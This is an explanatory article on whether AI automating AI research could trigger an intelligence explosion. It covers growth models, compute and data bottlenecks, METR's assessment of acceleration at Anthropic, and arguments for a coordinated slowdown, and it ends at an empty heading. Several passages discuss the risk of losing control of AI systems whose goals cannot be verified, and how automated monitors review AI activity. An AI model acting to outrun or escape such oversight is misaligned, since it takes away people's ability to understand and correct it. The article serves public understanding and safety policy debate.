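# Why a full-speed intelligence explosion could require a coordinated slowdown

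## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would "maximum speed" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a steep acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems doing AI research. Better systems do better research, which produces still better systems, and each round may take less time than the last. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since at least the 1960s. It became a question for governments in the mid-2020s, when frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, began handing much of their research to those models.

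### From Good's machine to the present definition

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He wrote that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any ...". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than any person could, those machines would design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Much of the present debate concerns this proviso, which many quotations omit (Gizmodo printed the full sentence).

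The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument in three steps, each of which an opponent could dispute. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. It argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A deliberate slowdown would fall under the last two, so this version of the argument applies only if nobody intervenes.

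Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster without necessarily getting smarter. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so in theory there would be infinitely many doublings within that time. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out, but the example shows that progress can accelerate abruptly even if each doubling takes the same amount of work, because the designers speed up along with the computers.

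Good and Chalmers describe levels of intelligence, but the definition now in use concerns the rate of progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that packs years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. By this definition, an explosion can start once AI work makes AI research much faster, even if no machine outdoes people at everything. The threshold is imprecise, and Chan, Winter and colleagues concede that nobody has yet worked out exactly how to tell when an explosion has begun.

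The related term "recursive self-improvement" causes some confusion because people use it in both a strict and a loose sense. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, it means an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help, and the company said it had not reached that point. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), used the term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. The loose sense is more useful for questions about speed, because progress can accelerate long before people stop being involved in AI development.

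### How AI research works, and where AI can replace people

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model on vast amounts of data, using thousands of specialised chips. They then adjust them further in a shorter stage called post-training, for instance by letting the model attempt tasks and rewarding success. AI researchers look for ways to do all this better.

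*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work roughly into four recurring parts. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to try first. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling data. They run the experiments, which can be as simple as starting a job or can require monitoring one spread over many machines and stepping in when it goes wrong. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. AI can contribute at every stage, but it has advanced furthest in coding. There is early evidence that AI systems can help choose ideas by predicting which of two proposals will score better on a benchmark, in some cases more accurately than human experts. The paper, published in March 2026, found little data on how well AI could monitor large training runs.

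It also matters who checks the work and who makes the decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the transfer from people to AI into execution, review and decision-making. Anthropic has largely handed execution to AI. In November 2026 its own model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the code that entered its codebase. Review is also shifting to AI. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Decision-making has shifted least. People still set the broad research direction and approve the consequential steps, such as starting an expensive training run or releasing a model.

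Developers have a reason to automate the remaining human steps, because a process runs only as fast as its slowest stage. Anthropic has reported that Claude's working sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Once AI has sped up everything else, removing that wait saves more time than any further improvement in the code, and the speed a company gives up by keeping a person in place grows each year. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push developers to hand these steps over to AI too.

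Automation cannot by itself supply the physical inputs to AI research. Experiments and training runs use computing hardware, or "compute", and a top model can take three months or more to train. But AI can supply vast amounts of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reach expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's, one frontier developer's current chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

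### Three feedback loops

Compute could grow too, since AI can also help make chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI, each with its own delay.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and techniques that turn a given stock of chips into capable models. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. Post-training improvements take much less time, so part of this loop can run faster.

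In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines TSMC uses. Better chips then train better AI. The first chips of a new design can be made within weeks, but making a useful quantity takes many months. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled roughly every 12 months. If the number of chips has grown at the same rate, factories would need about a year to make as many new chips as the world already has. Developers could shorten the wait by using a larger share of the new chips in their biggest training runs.

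In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run chip factories, along with the mines and transport that supply them. A chip factory takes years to build. This loop overlaps with what economists of AI call an industrial explosion, the self-reinforcing growth of physical production in general.

One reason to expect software to lead is its shorter generation time, which is the time a loop takes to go from one AI system to its improved successor. Davidson and colleagues add that software work is entirely virtual, and that AI companies own the workflows they want to automate and can generate the training data for doing it. By contrast, much of the knowledge in chip design passes from master to apprentice inside other firms. Testing a new manufacturing technique requires physical experiments, and chip production needs advanced robotics, where progress has been relatively slow. Davidson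 and colleagues therefore expect the software loop to start first, followed by chip design and then chip production, with the earlier loops continuing as later ones join. An explosion driven by software alone could be the most sudden. If the software loop proved too weak to sustain an explosion, the chip loops might still produce a later, more gradual one.

Feedback loops are common in technology, and most don't lead to an explosion. Better chips, for example, have long powered the tools that engineers use to design the next ones. Whether a loop becomes explosive depends on how much of the next improvement it supplies. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05%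 of its working time, so its next improvements arrive 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products did nearly all the work of its staff, the same 10% gain would speed up the next round by close to 10%. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. Automating AI research pushes the software loop toward crossover.

### What "maximum speed" means

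"Maximum speed" is the pace of AI progress when every developer scales up automated research as fast as its inputs allow. Those inputs are chips, electricity, data, money and whatever human labour the work still needs. No developer slows down to study a new model for longer, whether by choice or because a law or agreement requires it. The definition doesn't specify a rate, which could be modest if experiments turn out to need far more chips than the world can make, or very high if they don't.

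Estimates in this field often describe maximum speed without using the phrase. Davidson and colleagues set aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict when they judge how likely each feedback loop is to keep accelerating. They note that including these obstacles lowers the overall likelihood. This kind of forecast is a baseline for deciding whether anyone should slow down and by how much, not a prediction of what will happen.

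Bostrom's older terms instead describe the time between the first machine with roughly human-level general intelligence and the first radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate takeoff months or years, and a fast takeoff minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. The reading guide's writer was not persuaded, objecting that rising effort on a project falls far short of the project supplying most of its own inputs.

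When present-day writers discuss maximum speed, they mostly mean a moderate takeoff in these categories. A takeoff that depends on three-month training runs cannot happen in an afternoon, and Davidson and colleagues consider an extremely sudden transition unlikely because every feedback loop has a built-in delay. Post-training is the most likely way around that delay because its cycle is much shorter. The argument for a coordinated slowdown therefore doesn't depend on AI becoming superintelligent overnight. A takeoff lasting months or years would leave some time to respond, which is why the question of slowing down arises at all.

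The pace multiplier is the number of years of AI progress, measured at today's pace, that happen in one calendar year. At a multiplier of 10, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks, and a three-month safety review would span two and a half years of progress. The multiplier doesn't measure how long the pace will last, and it covers only AI. Progress in medicine or manufacturing could be much slower. Chan and colleagues calculate that a tenfold pace could arrive within about a year and a half of full automation, using a growth model whose assumptions need a close look (see "How fast could AI improve AI, and what would hold it back?").

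### The argument as premises

The case for a coordinated slowdown has five premises:

1. Once AI does most AI research, AI progress could accelerate sharply.
2. Technology and the economy would follow, with decades of change arriving in a few years.
3. People and institutions could not steer change at that speed, or keep reliable control of the AI systems behind it.
4. No company or country can safely slow down alone, because rivals would carry on.
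5. A joint slowdown is feasible, and worth what it would cost.

If all five hold, the developers and governments concerned should slow down together. If only the last one fails, a slowdown may be necessary but infeasible, or it may do more harm than it prevents.

Much of this chain appears in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories see a real risk that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and they write that competition discourages every company and country from slowing on its own. They are more guarded on the fifth premise. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, meaning deliberate limits on how fast frontier capabilities rise, but they do not ask anyone to use those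 tools yet.

Every premise is in dispute. Chan and colleagues, who take the prospect of an explosion seriously, call the evidence for it preliminary and sometimes mixed. They also say that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an explosion would be hard to steer, because the world would face a run of hard decisions much faster than human institutions can handle, with no room for slow trial and error. But AI could also speed up safety research and government. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the danger of losing control does not depend on an explosion, since companies are already delegating research to systems whose goals they cannot verify.

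The sharpest disagreement about the remedy is among people who want one. Amodei favours pacing, in which training continues but companies take adequate time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm that it is. In a follow-up essay of November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The forecaster Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small, and disagrees. Lifland argues that making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international deal. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

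## How fast could AI improve AI, and what would hold it back?

Economists examine the first premise, about acceleration, with a small mathematical model of how research effort improves software. Its two inputs are how much effort AI could supply and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### The size of an automated workforce

Chan and colleagues get their figure of "at least millions" of automated researchers by dividing the number of tokens OpenAI could generate in a day by the number one researcher would generate in a working day. Tokens are the small fragments of text that AI models process. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate on the order of 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives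 20 million researchers. Because tokens per working day is a rough figure, they vary it from 50,000 to 5 million, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes today's running costs and that OpenAI would use all of its capacity for running models on automated researchers, leaving none for customers. But a company that kept nine tenths of its capacity for customers would still have between 200,000 and 20 million automated researchers.

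A workforce a thousand times larger won't necessarily make progress a thousand times faster. Researchers duplicate each other's work and use up the easy ideas first.

### The growth model

Chan and colleagues represent both effects in an equation that economists often use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, the amount of AI capability a fixed stock of hardware yields, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is research effort, counted in effective researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

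Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers stays the same and β is positive, this rate falls as A rises, so a field staffed by people has to keep recruiting to hold its rate of progress steady.

Full automation changes the picture because better software supplies more researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives:

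growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and progress speeds up as software improves. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. This is usually expressed as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles software quality, which provides more than enough new researchers for the next doubling.

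The step E = kA is easiest to defend when better software means that each AI researcher takes less compute to run. If it instead makes each AI researcher smarter, nobody knows how many ordinary researchers the smarter one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

### A worked example

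In their illustration, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training.

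A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings of software quality. If we round up to nine, the doublings take a total of 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. By then software quality is 512 times its starting level.

The result depends heavily on r. Suppose instead that λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so r is 0.8. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the last. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which r is 1.

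| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 7.8 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
| Time for all nine | 17 months | 40.5 months | 75 months |

All three columns start from today's pace, but handing research to millions of AI workers might cause an immediate jump. Davidson and colleagues expect an initial speed-up even if the feedback loop then proves too weak to sustain it. This matters most when r is below 1. If automation immediately multiplied research effort by ten, with λ = 0.8 and β = 1 as before, the pace would jump to about 6.3 times today's and then fade. It would return to today's pace a little over two years later. By then, software quality would have risen 10,000-fold, an increase that would take about five years at today's pace. An r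 below 1 therefore rules out runaway acceleration but still allows a burst of several years' progress.

### What the data say about r

In this model, if research effort grows at a steady rate, software quality eventually grows at r times that rate, so researchers can estimate r by dividing the historical growth rate of software quality by that of research effort. The most widely used estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research institute Epoch AI. Its central estimate is 1.89 for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is 0.38 to 2.71, so only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1.

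Other estimates cluster around the same threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published values from 0.83, for computer chess, to a range of 1 to 4, and adds a new estimate of 1.07. On these estimates, progress could either accelerate or fade.

The historical data probably overstate r, because they come from years when developers were also using far more computing power, and some ideas pay off only at large scale. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose value depends on scale. If only that remainder counted, r would be about 0.1. This is an extreme reading, since an explosion would begin on very large clusters of chips, where scale-dependent ideas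 already work. Still, progress on a fixed stock of hardware could be much slower than the historical data suggest.

Other biases make r look too low. Most estimates count only gains from the first stage of training, not those from post-training or from the software that lets models use tools. They also treat a smarter researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. If no number of ordinary researchers can replace a brilliant one, these estimates undervalue gains in intelligence.

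Some errors could also bias the results in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who have published papers in a field. This misses researchers in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, which matters if the number of those researchers grew at a different rate. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they call for experiments.

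### Generation time and long training runs

If the worked example is continued, it produces infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 19 months. Chalmers's speed explosion has the same absurd consequence. Mathematicians call the point where this happens a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal singularity, and shows that even in the mathematics, one arises less easily than the standard model suggests.

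Here r is the ratio λ/β, but in Ord's paper it is the exponent on A after the substitution, 1 + λ − β. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ elsewhere. For instance, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give a ratio of 1.5 and an exponent of 1.2.

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord attributes this partly to the choice of equation. If dA/dt is A × log(A), for example, A grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date. As long as improvement is continuous, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date is a narrow special case.

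Real improvement comes in steps, however, because someone has to design, train and deploy each new system before it can contribute. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up sound from the loudspeaker it feeds. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. The corresponding delay in AI research is the generation time, which is how long it takes to produce each new system.

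If the generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity however large the gains are. Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to sum to a finite total, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on sum to 1, while the sum of the gains grows without limit. Even a fixed gain per round is enough if the generation times shrink this way. Ord concludes that the default expectation is faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, because developers are very unlikely to be able to push generation times all the way to zero.

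In the worked example, the third doubling already takes 2.6 months, less than a three-month training run. At ten times today's pace, software quality would double about every two weeks, so to keep that pace, a model that took three months to train would have to be about 100 times better than its predecessor.

A three-month generation time would slow the explosion in the worked example without preventing it. If the automated workforce improves only when a new model arrives, once every three months, and everything else stays the same, the pace passes ten times its starting level after about 27 months instead of 17.

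Developers might also shorten the delay by relying more on post-training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so developers might keep shortening them. But an efficiency gain used to shorten a run can't also be used to train a better model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either approach could shorten the delay.

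Ord sketches what could follow if generation time does reach a minimum. Progress starts at the exponential rate set by human researchers, and the growth rate climbs as automation shortens each generation. Once generations cannot get any shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential, and it levels off only when AI approaches some ceiling on capability. Ord thinks even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

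The same work suggests that an explosion would be hard to forecast from measurements. Whether growth heads for a singularity depends on its whole future path, and a few months of measurements cover only a small part of that path. Suppose AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Under the standard model, this pattern would suggest growth toward infinity, but it also fits growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity. For this reason, Ord suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times.

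### Computing power for experiments

The growth model leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Automation could supply millions of researchers, but they might still have to wait for chips. Whether this shortage stops an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress. At zero, researchers and chips are useful only in fixed proportions.

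In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how each company's mix of chips and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. They got opposite answers from two versions of the model.

The simpler version treats all research computing power alike. Chips became far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought far more of them per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, so clever researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. The other version counts only experiments close in size to the best current model. As models grew, the cost of those experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them. This gives σ = −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable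 from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

On the pessimistic estimate, software alone could produce an explosion only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible because, if it were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion on their own.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, and they depend on the strong assumption that every company split its spending between research computing and training in the same ratio every year. Whitfill and Wu took that ratio, one dollar for research computing to every three for training, from a single press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different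 estimate for OpenAI that year, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not by itself distort σ, but treating the ratio as constant would if it changed over the decade.

It is uncertain how well researchers can learn what works in a large model by experimenting on small ones. They already do this to some extent, using formulas that predict a large model's performance from a series of smaller models. If tests at one-thousandth of full size are reliable, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. But this fixed gain only raises the limit on the number of tests, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests to overcome the bottleneck.

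Software progress might accelerate a great deal before a bottleneck limits it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula in which σ measures how easily labour can substitute for chips. If σ is about 0.83, chips eventually limit progress, but unlimited superintelligent labour with no additional chips would still make software progress about 30 times as fast as today. If σ is near zero, there would be almost no speed-up.

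Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test in which a company gives its teams random amounts of research labour and computing power, then compares the results. Because this would be expensive, they also propose a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

### Data

A shortage of training data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

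*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving systems, describes a mathematical argument that language models cannot improve without bound if they learn only from their own output. To avoid that limit, they would need either a continuing signal from outside or the ability to build symbolic models, which current systems cannot do. The survey concludes that a system can improve itself repeatedly and still have a limit on how far it can improve.

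An automated laboratory's experiments would bring in new information, so it would not be closed in this sense. In mathematics and coding, developers already train models on the models' own successful attempts. Much of AI research suits this method, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see within hours whether the result is better. A lack of data is therefore less likely to prevent an explosion in AI research than to limit what the resulting systems can do in other fields. Biology experiments, for instance, cost more and give slower, noisier feedback.

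Cunningham and colleagues' model separates narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so AI's progress in improving algorithms could accelerate without its progress in most other kinds of work accelerating too.

### Tasks that resist automation

The arithmetic so far has assumed that AI does everything. If some tasks still need people, those tasks can limit how fast research goes. For example, if AI did 90% of research work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at the same speed as before, research would become only ten times faster, assuming every task is indispensable.

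The limit depends heavily on how indispensable the remaining tasks are. In the model Tadepalli uses, it rises from 10 times to about 370 times if tasks can substitute for one another to a moderate degree (σ = 0.61). The economist Benjamin Jones takes a similar view of research in general in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, where he argues that the gain depends on what share of the tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

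The limit also moves as AI takes over more tasks. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model software and hardware research together. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, they find that an explosion is possible in principle despite the bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough in both fields. This result is a mathematical condition, and Chan and colleagues note that there is no good evidence about which tasks will be automated last or how much those tasks will matter.

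Tadepalli tries to measure whether automation is fast enough, using a model in which people always do some share of the work. In this model, AI must improve in both capability, meaning the range of tasks it can take over, and efficiency, meaning how much work it gets out of each chip. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, developers spread the same chips over more tasks without gaining any researchers. Each kind of improvement therefore has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

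Tadepalli estimates capability using the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and software improvements account for an estimated 46% of its growth. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that people still do. These figures give a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold, while the efficiency return is only 1.07.

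Both estimates are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The calculation ranks research tasks by length alone, using 96 tasks as a guide to the rest. Choosing a research direction may take a person ten minutes and still be one of the last things AI learns to do well. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments and gives no special weight to AI that is better than any human at choosing what to work on.

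Uneven automation could also make progress come in bursts. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that runs two processes, only one of which AI can make more efficient. The total compute needed falls quickly at first, but once the improved process needs little, the other accounts for nearly all of the total and progress stalls. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI helps most where results are easy to check. AI can quickly tell whether a program runs faster, but testing a new model design takes much longer.

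### Limits to parallel work

Twenty million researchers can all contribute only if there is enough useful work to do in parallel. The growth model represents crowding with λ, which in the underlying theory should not exceed 1, because doubling the number of researchers should at most double the speed of progress. The worked example sets λ to 1.40, so doubling the researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. While r determines whether progress accelerates, λ has a large effect on how soon it reaches the tenfold pace. With r unchanged, lowering λ to 1 delays that pace from 17 months to about 23, and lowering it to 0.5 delays it to about 44.

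Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is still too generous, because any fixed λ implies that enough researchers can achieve any speed. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

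Some steps in AI research must also happen in order. Parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts to finish, and adding chips allows more runs at once but doesn't make each run shorter. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they learn. Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean the tools and methods for doing this, such as software that lets a team of AI agents coordinate on a project.

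The outcome then depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the usual model holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI software improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may speed up progress once without causing it to keep accelerating.

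Copies of an AI model start out with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain in coordination when AI replaces human researchers. But today's copies also share biases, so they may all overlook the same idea. Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

Hardly anyone has studied how strong these limits are. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed period. This would show how many agents can work on a problem before additional ones mostly repeat the others' work, and how much that number changes with better coordination tools.

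### Physical limits

Software cannot improve forever on a fixed stock of chips. As it nears the best possible algorithms, each further gain takes more work, so r must eventually fall below 1. Some parts of the system will reach their limits early. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

Software as a whole may be far from its limit. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could multiply the effective computing power of today's hardware by about 10^13 before reaching physical limits. They estimate that this would produce about four capability jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. Better chip technology could add about two more. The worked example reaches ten times today's pace after software has improved 512-fold, which is far short of that limit.

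Ord warns that an intelligence explosion might stop well short of what is possible. Today's neural networks may have a lower ceiling than other possible designs, and the AI system that starts the process may have weaknesses that its successors inherit. Ord also lists knowledge missing from the training data, such as skills people cannot put into words.

### How likely is acceleration?

Weighing the evidence in 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated a chance of about 50% that software alone could sustain accelerating progress. They raised this to about 75% if AI also improves chip technology, and to about 90% if AI and robots build the chips too. These estimates are for progress at maximum speed, with no human obstacles.

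Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research, though only partly automated, already sustains its own acceleration. In their model, it does if the product of three numbers is above 1: the return to research effort, the boost to research effort from more capable AI, and the boost to capability from better algorithms. They estimate the return to research effort at about 1 and the boost from algorithms at about 6.5, measuring capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The boost from more capable AI must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a one-point rise in the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

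Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the gains AI engineers report that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though they call the calculation very rough. They also find that the figure has been rising, and do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

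## Has AI progress already begun to speed up?

At least one frontier developer appears to be improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025. Most of the public evidence for this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published their own figures, which measure different things and don't all agree.

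### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

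The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR also estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is about 2 times as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

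Other reasonable ways of handling the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowers the figure to 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased internal models no longer fit a simpler account, in which the company made one large jump with its Mythos model and otherwise improved at the usual rate. The public models alone could still fit that account. If Mowshowitz is right, people outside the company may not be able to see an acceleration until some time after it begins.

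METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

That leaves the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, since they couldn't otherwise test their extra ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, compute supplies 45% of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half. This matters for forecasts because AI labour can multiply as software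 improves, while more experiment compute requires making and buying more chips.

Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement because they cannot see most of the relevant evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Readers can examine the benchmark calculation, but they have to take METR's word for the 80%. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

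METR's assessment found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### How much faster are the researchers?

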